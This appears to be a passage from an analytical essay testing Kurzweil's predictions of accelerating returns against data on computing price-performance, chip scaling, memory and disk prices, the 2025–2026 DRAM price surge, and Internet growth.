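The halving times here differ from Tuomi's because he converted annual price falls incorrectly. He wrote that a price falling by 41 percent a year halves in 24 months, but that is how long a price rising by 41 percent a year takes to double. A price falling at that rate is at 59 percent of its starting value after one year and 35 percent after two, so it halves in 16 months. The error matters because he used these figures to reject the claim that the price of computing halves every eighteen months. For the late 1990s, the first estimate implies that it halved slightly faster than that, while the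 second implies that it took almost four years, and he was right that such disagreement leaves the true rate unknown.

Kurzweil's figure, a price that halves every 1.6 years, is a fall of 35 percent a year, the same rate that Tuomi reported for microprocessors. The two disagreed mainly about whole computers, which also contain screens, keyboards and disk drives, and run software that uses up much of the extra speed. Moore complained that his new 196-megahertz machine did many things more slowly than his old 60-megahertz one. Over twenty years, the choice of measure makes a large difference. A price that falls by 14 percent a year ends up 20 times lower, one that falls by 22 percent about 140 times lower, and one that halves every 1.6 years about 5,800 times lower.

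Of these measures, calculations per dollar is the most relevant to the singularity narrative, because Kurzweil's forecasts depend on how much a machine can compute. It can improve faster than the price of a transistor because transistors also became faster. If their price halves every 1.6 years and their speed doubles every three, the cost of one switching operation halves in just over a year (1/1.6 + 1/3 is about 0.96 halvings a year). The yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported for 2001 therefore depended on faster clocks as well as cheaper transistors.

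### Kurzweil's fitted curve

Kurzweil also committed himself to numbers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* includes a formula that he fitted to the computers of the twentieth century:

*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In 1900 the formula gives 10^(6 − 11), or one calculation every 28 hours. The 6 then grows 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2 percent a year. Because the 6 is in an exponent, its exponential growth makes *S* a double exponential. The doubling time of *S* is 0.301 divided by the yearly rise in the exponent, and it shrinks steadily.

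| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 10^0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.2 |
| 2010 | 10^12.1 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 0.9 |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 0.9 |

Kurzweil predicted that in about 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of a human brain's capacity. The result for that year agrees with his prediction.

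The curve describes the twentieth century reasonably well. Moravec's chart of 150 computers in *ROBOT* (1998) shows a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and then a thousandfold gain per decade. Those figures imply doubling times of four years, two years and one year. But agreement among studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because many researchers have reused Moravec's data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares the main long-run series and finds that Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec, as did Koh and Magee. Nordhaus's growth rates by decade also don't rise smoothly. He found no progress before the 1940s, growth below 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and growth of about 80 percent a year after 1980.

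Everything after 2000 is a real forecast, since Kurzweil fitted the formula to earlier machines.

### The curve against real chips

Checking the forecast requires deciding what counts as a calculation. Scientific programs usually multiply numbers stored in 32 or 64 bits. Neural networks work well with 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and a chip can do many more operations per second at these lower precisions. Kurzweil noted that his curve after 2000 assumes neural-network calculations, which are cheaper than general ones, so it is fair to compare the curve with 8-bit figures.

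The table's 2023 rows use manufacturers' specifications and prices collected in the post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), with corrections from its comments. The post mislabels the two gaming cards' 32-bit speeds as 8-bit. The 2025 rows use data from the research group Epoch AI, which multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Dividing by eight gives 8-bit operations per second.

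| Hardware | Precision | Price | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Times below the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, 2023 | 32-bit | $270 | 8.0 × 10^13 | 135 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2023 | 32-bit | $1,600 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 210 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2023 | 8-bit | $1,600 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26 |
| Nvidia H100, 2023 | 8-bit | $30,600 | 6.5 × 10^13 | 165 |
| Google TPU v5e, 2023 | 8-bit | $4,730 (estimate) | 8.3 × 10^13 | 130 |
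| Average AI chip sold in late 2025 | 8-bit | various | 1.8 × 10^14 | 290 |
| Google TPU v6e, 2025 | 8-bit | cost to Google | 4.5 × 10^14 | 110 |

All of them fall well short, and inflation explains only a little of the gap. If Kurzweil meant 2005 dollars, his $1,000 was worth about $1,560 in 2023, which cuts the shortfalls for that year by about a third. Other adjustments would widen the gap, because Epoch AI's prices exclude the server around the chip or card, and all the speeds are theoretical peaks, which AI Impacts considers somewhere between somewhat optimistic and ten times too high.

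Counting simpler calculations does not close the gap either. If each bit counted as one calculation, the average chip of late 2025 would manage 1.4 × 10^15 calculations per second for $1,000, which is still only 1/36 of the formula's figure.

Kurzweil's own recent figures also fall short of his formula. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) said that a new Nvidia chip performed half a trillion calculations per second. He meant per dollar, since he compared it with 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar in 1939 and called the increase 75 quadrillion-fold. That is 5 × 10^14 for $1,000, whereas his formula gives 2.3 × 10^16 for 2024, about 46 times as much. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since his 2005 book, likewise finds that his data for 2023 fall two orders of magnitude short.

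Even the half trillion may be too high. Kurzweil gave 130 billion for a slightly older Google machine, so the figure had apparently almost quadrupled in about a year. He didn't name the Nvidia chip or its precision, but that spring Nvidia had announced its Blackwell chip with a headline speed of 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. At $40,000, the top of the price range its chief executive mentioned, this comes to half a trillion per dollar. The headline speed also assumed that the chip could skip zeros in half of the data. At 8-bit precision and without skipping zeros, the chip performs about 125 billion operations per second per dollar. If this was the chip he meant, the apparent jump came entirely from a change in what counts as a calculation.

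Because the curve is so steep, a shortfall by a factor of 46 amounts to a delay of only about five years, since the formula passed 5 × 10^14 in late 2018. But the lag is growing. The average chip sold in late 2025 was about eight years behind. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, the average chip will reach Kurzweil's 2023 level in about 2035.

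### From a curve to a straight line

*The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to Kurzweil's 2005 book, contains better evidence on whether progress has accelerated. For several periods, it gives how many times more computing a dollar bought at the end than at the start. Each multiple implies an average doubling time, which can be compared with the formula's. The first row uses the figures from Kurzweil's talk.

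| Period | Increase per dollar | Average doubling time | The formula's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–2023 | 19 quadrillion | 19 months | 17 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion | 19 months | 16 months |
| 1969–2016 | 2.8 billion | 18 months | 16 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200 | 16 months | 12 months |

For the last period, the formula predicts about a 220,000-fold increase, twenty times the 11,200-fold increase that Kurzweil reports. The actual doubling times barely change from row to row, and a switch to simpler calculations could account for the slightly shorter one at the end. The best machine of 2023 in his data was a Google chip that works with 8-bit numbers. If the best machine of 2005 worked with 32-bit numbers, then counting bits instead of operations reduces the increase to 2,800-fold, and the doubling time goes back to 19 months.

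Kurzweil now describes the graph as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale and gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, compared with about one year in 2005. His data therefore support claim 1, that information technology improves exponentially, but count against claim 2, that the rate of improvement keeps rising. He still presents them as confirming the law of accelerating returns, but his 2024 book explains the law by saying that each advance makes the next one easier to design, which could also produce steady exponential growth.

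Other researchers found a clear slowdown after the early 2000s, followed by a partial recovery. AI Impacts estimated that between about 2011 and 2017 the cheapest hardware took 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold, which is a doubling time of three to five years. Another AI Impacts analysis, of the machines with the best price-performance, found a doubling time of 3.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning and 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. For 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found 1.7 years, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 2.3. None of these is close to the 0.9 years the formula requires, or even to the 1.2 years implied by Nordhaus's figure for the 1980s and 1990s. The acceleration that Nagy and colleagues found in data up to the early 2000s has not continued.

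The latest figure also covers a period of large swings. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Measuring either stretch alone would give a misleading picture of the trend.

### The case that the trend still holds

On steve.blog (2021), the investor Steve Jurvetson extended Kurzweil's chart to 122 years and argued that the trend would probably continue for another twenty. He made two good points. Customers buy computation, not transistors, so the end of Moore's law in its original sense need not matter to them. Leadership had also already passed from Intel's general-purpose processors to Nvidia's graphics chips and then to chips designed for neural networks, as it had once passed from vacuum tubes to transistors.

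His chart is weaker evidence for the rate of progress. Each mark on its vertical axis represents a factor of 100, and the whole chart covers a factor of 10^19, so hardware a hundred times slower than the trend predicts sits just one mark too low and still appears to fit. The newest points also involve guesswork, because Google's chips were not on sale and Jurvetson had to estimate their speed. He later learned from Google that he had put their performance per dollar slightly too high.

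The *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* post takes up the objection that recent studies find doubling times of two years or more. Its reply is Kurzweil's argument about S-curves: a short period captures only one technology, such as the graphics chip, and the next should bring progress back to the long-run curve. By 2030, it suggests, ordinary exponential growth would make calculations about 10 times cheaper than in 2023, while the accelerating curve would make them something like 1,000 times cheaper. (Kurzweil's printed formula gives about 260.)

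Between early 2023 and late 2025, the tenfold path required an improvement of about 2.5 times and the thousandfold path about 15 times. Epoch AI's average rose 2.5 times, in line with the tenfold path. An average across all sales could miss a breakthrough that few people had bought yet, but the best chip in the data improved at most 4.6 times over the same period. A new technology could still arrive before 2030, but to reach the thousandfold path it would also have to make up for the shortfall so far.

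A commenter on the post blamed Nvidia's profits instead. If the company earned 80 to 90 percent of the price of each chip, as press reports claimed, selling at cost would improve price-performance by up to ten times. The objection is fair, since a shortage can hide technical progress in any measure that uses prices, but profits can't explain the whole gap. AMD made almost no operating profit in 2023, and its card is 135 times below the formula. Google's TPU v6e is 110 times below it, even though Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which doesn't include Nvidia's margin.

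It is also unclear how much calculations per dollar matter. Ross Pantone, replying to Jurvetson, proposed measuring the cost of completing a task, because better algorithms can reduce the number of operations it needs. Jurvetson answered that only a universal measure can be used across a century. Both are right, but they wanted to measure different things. Pantone's measure could show rapid progress in artificial intelligence while the hardware curve flattened, so the failure of the formula doesn't by itself mean that machines have become intelligent more slowly than Kurzweil expected.

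### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Around 2005, chip makers lost one of the two improvements behind Kurzweil's yearly doubling. Until then, smaller transistors were faster and used less power, a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the number of switches per second.

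Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7, and the clock can run 1/0.7 times as fast, so each transistor uses

0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

of its former power. Twice as many transistors at half the power give off the same heat as before. For three decades, therefore, each generation of chips could be denser and faster without running hotter.

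By about 2005 designers could no longer lower the voltage much, because a transistor that switches at a very low voltage never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as the switching threshold falls. If the voltage *V* stays the same, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7) = 1. Each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and because there are twice as many, the chip gives off twice the heat. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat rises by 40 percent per generation.

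Intel's fastest chips went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 38-fold gain. Twenty years later its fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the 2004 speed. Vinge had said that hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s if the singularity were not going to happen, and clock speed, which is only one measure of performance, did level off then.

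Designers responded by using the extra transistors to run calculations in parallel, first by putting several processor cores on each chip and then by turning to graphics chips with thousands of simple arithmetic units. This helps programs that can be split into many similar pieces, such as neural networks, but it does much less for programs in which each step depends on the last. AI Impacts points out that graphics chips reach their high speeds only on regular calculations that can run in parallel. For other kinds of computing, the slowdown since 2005 has been more severe than the figures for AI chips suggest.

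They also used fewer bits for each number. The number of bits per value largely determines how many operations fit into a given area of chip, as Epoch AI notes, because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. Slides by the Google chip designer Norm Jouppi describe how the company's software stored 32-bit values in 16 bits even before Google built its own training chips.

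Using fewer bits per number has a large effect on the trend. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, measured as operations multiplied by bits. That makes it 37 times more cost-effective. The P100's fastest format used 16 bits and the GB300's uses 4, so counting operations alone would raise the gain in cost-effectiveness to about 150 times and shorten its doubling time from 1.7 years to 1.25. Progress from shorter formats must end, because 32 bits can be halved only five times before reaching one bit, and chipmakers have already halved them three times.

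Moving data has become another bottleneck. In Epoch AI's survey of machine-learning hardware, calculation speed doubles every 2.3 years, but the speed at which chips read from memory doubles only every 4.1 years. Over a decade, calculation becomes about 20 times faster and memory reading about 5 times faster, so chips are idle for more of the time.

Electricity use also limits how cheap a calculation can become in practice. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. At that efficiency, a machine that met Kurzweil's formula for 2026 would draw about 39 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, this $1,000 computer would use $1,000 of electricity every eleven days. To follow the curve in practice, hardware has to become more energy-efficient almost as fast as it becomes cheaper, and the end of Dennard scaling made that much harder.

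### What a transistor costs now

Transistors have continued to shrink, but more slowly. A reader of steve.blog summarised an interview in which the chip designer Jim Keller said that the area of a circuit was falling to 0.6 of its former size every two years. At that rate, density doubles every 2.7 years instead of every two. Keller said that computer performance was doubling every three or four years. He still expected another ten or twenty years of shrinking, and estimated that a transistor could in principle be a million times smaller than those of the time.

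Progress since then has been even slower than Keller's figure. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. (The name is a marketing label, and no part of the transistor is 2 nanometres long.) TSMC says a typical chip design fits a little over 15 percent more transistors into the same area than in the 3-nanometre generation two years earlier. At that pace density would take about ten years to double, compared with Moore's two. One generation is weak evidence of a trend, especially since this one also changed the transistor's shape to reduce leakage.

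The trend in cost is worse. Moore's original observation was about the cheapest way to make a component, and for decades each new generation lowered that cost because density rose faster than the price of processing a silicon wafer. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, told an industry conference in 2023 that the cost of a transistor had stayed roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but trade-press reports put a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000 and a 3-nanometre one at about $20,000. If those reports are right, a 2-nanometre transistor costs around 30 percent more than a 3-nanometre one. Transistor costs no longer halve every 1.6 years, the rate Kurzweil cited against Tuomi in 2003.

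Chips can still gain transistors by getting bigger. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as current equipment can print, but this doesn't make each transistor cheaper. The gains in price-performance since 2023 must therefore have come largely from other sources, such as shorter numbers, circuits that do little except multiply matrices, and changes in what sellers charge. In 1975 Moore credited a hundredfold gain to "circuit and device cleverness", more than to either larger chips or smaller components, and thought this source was nearly exhausted. (Tuomi objected that the calculation relied on a 64,000-component chip that did not exist.) Clever design has kept producing gains for much longer than Moore expected, but not at a predictable rate, so it is a poor basis for a formula that extends to 2049.

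### Did official prices hide the gains?

Official statistics seemed to show an even sharper slowdown. The American producer price index for microprocessors fell rapidly until the early 2000s and then by less than 10 percent a year. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015) that much of this slowdown was an illusion.

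The official index used the matched-model method, which worked as long as Intel cut the price of its old chips whenever it launched better ones. In the mid-2000s Intel largely stopped doing so. Suppose a chip costs $300 this year and next, and next year Intel introduces another that is 70 percent faster, also at $300. Neither chip's price changes, so the matched-model index records no fall. But a buyer of the new chip gets 70 percent more performance for the same money, so the price of a given amount of performance has fallen by 41 percent.

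Byrne, Oliner and Sichel built a hedonic price index for processors, using measured performance and prices soon after launch. It fell by more than 40 percent a year in the years up to 2013, fast enough to halve in under 16 months. If this is right, processors were getting cheaper about as fast as desktop computers had in the late 1990s, even though clock speeds had stalled.

Their explanation of the bias is convincing and gives good reason not to treat the official index as evidence that progress had stopped. The size of their correction is less certain. AI Impacts estimates that performance per dollar improved by only 15 to 26 percent a year from about 2011 to 2017, whether measured by theoretical peak speed or by scores on a standard benchmark, whereas the hedonic index implies at least 67 percent. The two studies cover periods that only partly overlap, and they used different tests, prices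 and selections of chips. The gap between their results is as wide as the one between the estimates that Tuomi compared in 2002.

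## The cost of storing a bit

Kurzweil made the same claim about memory as about calculation, and price lists for memory go back to the 1950s. Computers store data mainly in DRAM, on hard disks and in flash. DRAM, or working memory, holds whatever the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. Hard disks keep data as magnetised spots on a spinning platter, and flash keeps it as electric charge trapped on a chip.

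In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth in memory chips was to be expected. Magnetic storage was better evidence for his argument because it depends largely on mechanical and electromagnetic advances, so a similar curve there would show that the pattern extended beyond Moore's law. In his 2005 book, he wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace" and that the amount of DRAM a dollar buys doubles every 1.5 years.

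The source note for that book's disk chart, *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar*, cites prices up to 2004 from a list kept by John McCallum, a retired computer science professor. McCallum continued adding to the list for almost twenty years afterward, so the later entries show whether the trend continued in a series that Kurzweil himself used.

### Where the curves bent

McCallum generally recorded the lowest prices he could find. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) and *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) convert his figures to 2020 dollars, which the table also uses. The table's DRAM column gives rough prices from the start of each year. Its disk column gives the lowest price of each year up to 2005, from *digital_storage_price*, mble's copy of his list, and a single quoted price for each later year. The 2010 price comes from DigiPen's price log, *Cost Comparisons*.

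| Year | DRAM, $ per gigabyte | Halving time since previous row | Disk, $ per gigabyte | Halving time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 200,000 | | 6,500 | |
| 1995 | 50,000 | 2.5 years | 360 | 1.2 years |
| 2000 | 2,000 | 1.1 years | 6.10 | 0.9 years |
| 2005 | 200 | 1.5 years | 0.54 | 1.4 years |
| 2010 | 20 | 1.5 years | 0.07 | 1.7 years |
| 2015 | 9 | 4.3 years | 0.035 | 5 years |
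| 2020 | 3 | 3.2 years | 0.019 | 5.7 years |

Prices fell fastest in the late 1990s, just before Kurzweil published his essay. Until then, the time prices took to halve was shrinking, as claim 2 requires, and Nagy and colleagues found the same in storage data that ended soon afterwards. It has lengthened since, though a long average conceals this. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* reports that prices fell 36 percent a year from 1957 onwards, which halves them every 1.5 years and matches Kurzweil's figure, but only 15 percent a year from 2010.

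The growth in DRAM chip capacity began to slow well before the fall in prices did. According to a standard textbook quoted by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years for twenty years. From 1998 they doubled it only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once. Capacity grew about 32-fold from 1998 to 2010, whereas at the old pace it would have grown 256-fold.

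The fall in disk prices slowed later and more sharply. Komorowski, in *History of HDD Cost*, found that the space a dollar buys had doubled every 14 months for thirty years. Then in October 2011 floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories, and prices rose. Prices never returned to the old trend, as they should have once the factories reopened if the floods were the cause. Muehlhauser and Rieber's view that the floods explained the slowdown, "at least for now", was reasonable a few years after the event but looks wrong today. If prices had kept halving every 14 months after 2010, a gigabyte would have cost about 0.016 cents in 2020, and a 16-terabyte drive about $2.50. The actual price was about 120 times higher.

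Cai's *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* reports that gains slowed markedly from about 2016 and that prices barely fell from the middle of 2019 to the end of 2020. That slowdown was partly temporary. The backup company Backblaze, which buys disks in bulk, reports in *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* that it paid over 11 cents a gigabyte in 2009, just under 3 cents in 2017 and 1.4 cents in 2022. Without adjusting for inflation, its price halved about every four and a half years throughout that period. This is still roughly exponential improvement, but at about a quarter of the old speed.

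Cai also noticed why disk storage can't get much cheaper unless each disk holds more. In December 2020 the cheapest drives cost about $40 whether they held 250 gigabytes or a terabyte, since every drive needs a motor, a case and a set of heads. A two-terabyte drive cost only about $10 more. Once a manufacturer has cut the cost of those parts, the price of a bit depends on how many bits fit on the platter.

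### Charge, grains and layers

Each technology ran into a different physical obstacle. A DRAM cell is a transistor and a capacitor, and the capacitor stores a 1 or a 0 as the presence or absence of charge. To read it, the chip charges a long wire to half the supply voltage and connects the cell to it. The wire's voltage then moves by

(*V*/2) × *C*/(*C* + *L*)

where *V* is the supply voltage, *C* the capacitance of the cell and *L* that of the wire. With a supply of 1.1 volts, a cell of 10 units and a wire of 40, the signal is 0.11 volts. Halve the cell's capacitance and it drops to 0.06 volts, which is harder to tell from noise. The charge also leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second, and a smaller store of charge leaves less to lose. Designers therefore can't let the capacitor shrink along with everything else. They have kept up its capacitance by making it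 taller and narrower, which gets harder with each generation.

On a disk the trouble is heat. The magnetic layer consists of tiny grains, each magnetised in one direction, and every bit needs a number of grains to give a clear signal. To pack bits more tightly, engineers have to make the grains smaller. But random thermal motion can flip a small grain, after an average time of roughly

10^−9 seconds × e^(*KV*/*kT*)

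Here *K* is the energy per unit of volume that holds the magnetisation in place, *V* is now the grain's volume, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. If the ratio *KV*/*kT* is 40, a grain keeps its direction for about seven years. A grain with a quarter less volume has a ratio of 30 and keeps its direction for about three hours. A material with a higher *K* would keep its direction longer, but the write head is too weak to magnetise it. Seagate solved this by putting a laser in the head to heat the spot during writing, and its drives of this kind reached 30 terabytes in 2024.

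Disk makers had overcome one such limit before. According to Mearian (2017), in *CW@50*, density was stalling at around 100 billion bits per square inch until 2005, when Toshiba and Seagate stood the bits upright instead of laying them flat and gained as much as a factor of ten. The next two gains were far smaller, with 25 percent in 2013 from overlapping the tracks like roof shingles and 50 percent in 2014 from filling drives with helium. Together they give a factor of 1.9, which would have taken just over a year at the old rate. Modis expected gains to shrink like this as a technology approaches its ceiling, though the laser may yet bring a larger gain.

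Flash makers also shrank their cells until electrons leaked from one to the next and corrupted the data. Meanwhile, they stored more bits in each cell, two from 1997 and three from 2008. Each added bit doubles the number of charge levels a cell must distinguish, to eight for three bits and sixteen for four, while the gain in capacity falls from 100 percent for the second bit to 50 for the third and 33 for the fourth.

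Stacking cells in layers rescued flash. By 2017 chips had 64 layers, and a Western Digital executive told Mearian that there was no physical limit to the height. But there is an economic limit, because each doubling saves less than the one before. If preparing a wafer costs as much as adding 32 layers, going from 32 to 64 layers cuts the cost of a bit by 25 percent, the next doubling by 17 percent and the one after by 10 percent. A bit can never cost less than its share of one layer, so manufacturers also have to make the layers cheaper.

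Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that chips would move into the third dimension when flat ones reached their limits, and flash chips did. But the price of flash began to fall more slowly too. McCallum's first flash price, from early 2003, was $258 a gigabyte. Mearian puts the price at $1 in 2010 and 26 cents in 2017. The price therefore took about ten and a half months to halve before 2010 and over three and a half years afterwards. These figures cover different products, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

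### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices have risen sharply since then. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports figures from the research firm Counterpoint for the third quarter of 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4 percent. The average price of a bit had therefore risen about 4.5-fold, to $1.90 a gigabit, or about $12 a gigabyte in 2020 dollars. The table's DRAM prices fell past that level in about 2013, though an average wholesale price isn't quite comparable with McCallum's bargain prices.

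Forecasters were slow to see how much memory prices would rise. In October 2025 the market research firm TrendForce (2025) raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in DRAM contract prices from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. By January it put that increase at 45–50 percent and expected another 55–60 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). A month later Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reported that TrendForce had raised its first-quarter forecast to 90–95 percent, with flash up 55–60 percent. The increases have since become smaller, but industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expected the shortage to get worse in 2027.

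AI data centres are the main cause of the rise in memory prices. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM chips stacked beside the processor. Makers give up about three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). Willison (2026) relays an estimate that HBM's share of memory wafers would rise from 2 percent to 20 percent by the end of 2026. With a fixed number of wafers, that would reduce the supply of ordinary memory by 18 percent and the total number of bits by 12 percent. Data centres also buy ordinary DRAM for their servers, and high prices deter them less than they deter laptop makers. Flash has been affected too, because data centres want flash drives and manufacturers moved some flash production to the more profitable DRAM.

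Limited supply also contributed to the rise in prices. Three companies make nearly all advanced memory, and after decades of seeing overproduction ruin their competitors, they would rather build too little capacity than too much. An industry with more companies would probably have added capacity sooner, and prices would have risen less.

### Price, cost and density

Does any of this count against technical progress? The price of a bit has two parts:

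price per bit = (cost of a wafer ÷ working bits per wafer) + profit per bit

Engineers mostly reduce the manufacturing cost of a bit, by fitting more bits on a wafer or processing the wafer more cheaply. A shortage raises the price above that cost. The clearest case is an old type of DRAM chip used in laptops, which reached $27.50 in October 2026, its nineteenth monthly record in a row. Rojas (2026) points out in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the chip had not changed. Its density was the same as before, and its manufacturing cost can hardly have changed as much as its price. The surge is therefore not evidence that engineers have become worse at making memory, and the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, quoted by TechSpot, is right to call it a historical anomaly.

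The same reasoning applies when prices collapse, but advocates of the trend are less careful about applying it then. In DigiPen's log, a gigabyte of memory cost about $70 in November 2007 and $20 the following April. The price fell because of a glut, not because the cost of making DRAM had dropped 70 percent in five months, and the German manufacturer Qimonda was insolvent within a year. Between 2000 and 2010, the price of a bit fell about a hundredfold while chip capacity grew only about 16-fold. Larger wafers and smaller chips account for some of the difference, but falling profits must account for some too. The table's steady halving every 1.5 years up to 2010 therefore overstates the engineering progress, just as the prices of 2026 understate it. Chip capacity gives an earlier and more reliable date for the slowdown, around 1998.

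A popular way of charting McCallum's data hides price rises. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) reproduces a chart that plots, for each year, the lowest price recorded up to then, so the line can't go up. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which extends the list to 2026 with Amazon prices, uses the cheapest listing of each month and can show a rise. A chart of record lows is useful for showing what engineers have achieved, but not what a dollar buys today.

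The price of memory still matters to the singularity narrative, because Kurzweil stated his law in terms of what a dollar buys. The shortage also bears on his assumption that more spending speeds up improvement. The AI boom has made DRAM, one of AI's main inputs, more expensive. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, buyers spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM and got 4 percent more of it. The profits may well pay for new factories and better processes, but the feedback he described would then arrive only after the years it takes to build them.

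### Did flash succeed the disk?

Kurzweil expected a new paradigm to take over when an old one levels off, and at first sight flash fits this pattern. It works on different physics from disks and has displaced them from most laptops. Its price also fell faster, by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2016 against 28 percent for disks, according to an analyst Mearian quotes. Flash overtook disks in capacity per drive too. In 2016, when the largest disks held about 10 terabytes, Samsung began shipping a 15-terabyte flash drive.

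But flash still costs more per bit than disk, and price per bit is the measure in Kurzweil's own chart. In 2017 flash cost about nine times as much. If both prices had kept falling at the rates just given, flash would have caught up by about 2024. Instead, *Memory prices hit new monthly high threatening tech hardware economics* (2026) put a terabit of flash at $25 in February 2026. That is 20 cents a gigabyte before the cost of building it into a drive, or about 14 times what Backblaze paid for finished disks in 2022. The shortage inflates this figure, but flash was more expensive than disk before it too. People paid more per bit to switch to flash because it is fast, small and silent and survives being dropped.

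Flash has not repeated what happened in computing, where transistors ended up both better and cheaper than vacuum tubes. It continued the improvements in speed and compactness but did not lower the minimum price of storing a bit. Magnetic storage is still the cheapest option, and its price decline has been slowing since about 2010. ITPro's *The history and evolution of storage* describes disks and flash as the two main choices of the past decade.

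Other candidates have done worse. Optical disks have almost disappeared from computers. Intel and Micron promoted a memory called 3D XPoint as a thousand times faster than flash, and Intel gave it up in 2022.

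## Network growth and the cost of carrying a bit

Kurzweil thought communications supported his law even more strongly than computers did. In 2001 he called growth in communications "even more explosive than in computation". He cited the number of machines on the Internet, the amount of data they exchanged, the speed of the main lines and the power of wireless links. A faster line is a technical improvement, but counts of machines and traffic also depend on how many people want to be online and what they do there.

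### Machines and people online

Kurzweil noted that the number of Internet hosts (computers with their own Internet addresses) grew from 20,000 to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. He argued that anyone who had plotted the early figures on a logarithmic axis could have predicted the later ones.

Growth was already slower than that by the time he wrote. Quadrupling in two years means doubling every year, but the number of hosts grew 67 percent in 1999, to 72.4 million, according to Computerworld's *internet host numbers top 72 million* (2000). InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* (2005) puts growth at 51 percent in 2000, 16.5 percent in 2002 and about 36 percent in both 2003 and 2004.

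These figures all come from the *Internet Domain Survey*, which the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) ran until January 2019. Its count passed a billion in 2014 and was still about a billion in the last survey. The Internet was still growing, but the survey covered only the older IPv4 addresses, which are 32 bits long, so only 2^32 (4.3 billion) can exist. As these ran out, new machines used the longer IPv6 addresses or shared one address with others in the same home or office. ISC ended the survey because it considered the results increasingly misleading.

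Other counts had become unreliable earlier. Mark Dranse reports that the European Hostcount, which counted 31,724 machines when it began in 1990, ranged from 211 million to 430 million during 2010. One reason was that operators had begun to block its queries for security.

Even a perfect count of internet hosts would have fallen below exponential growth. If hosts had doubled every year from 80 million in 2000, there would now be about 5 quadrillion, or 650,000 for every person on Earth.

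Counts of people have a firmer limit. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the Internet in 2026, 76 percent of the world's population (ITU (2026) revised its 2025 figure to 74 percent). The number can therefore grow by at most another third, plus whatever population growth adds. If *n* people are online and *K* could be, a simple model of how the Internet spreads is

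d*n*/d*t* = *rn*(1 − *n*/*K*)

New users arrive faster when more people are already online, because there is more to join, and more slowly when fewer people are left to recruit. At first *n*/*K* is close to zero and growth is exponential at the rate *r*. The growth rate falls to *r*/2 when half of the possible users have joined, and approaches zero as *n* approaches *K*. This produces the logistic S-curve that Modis used.

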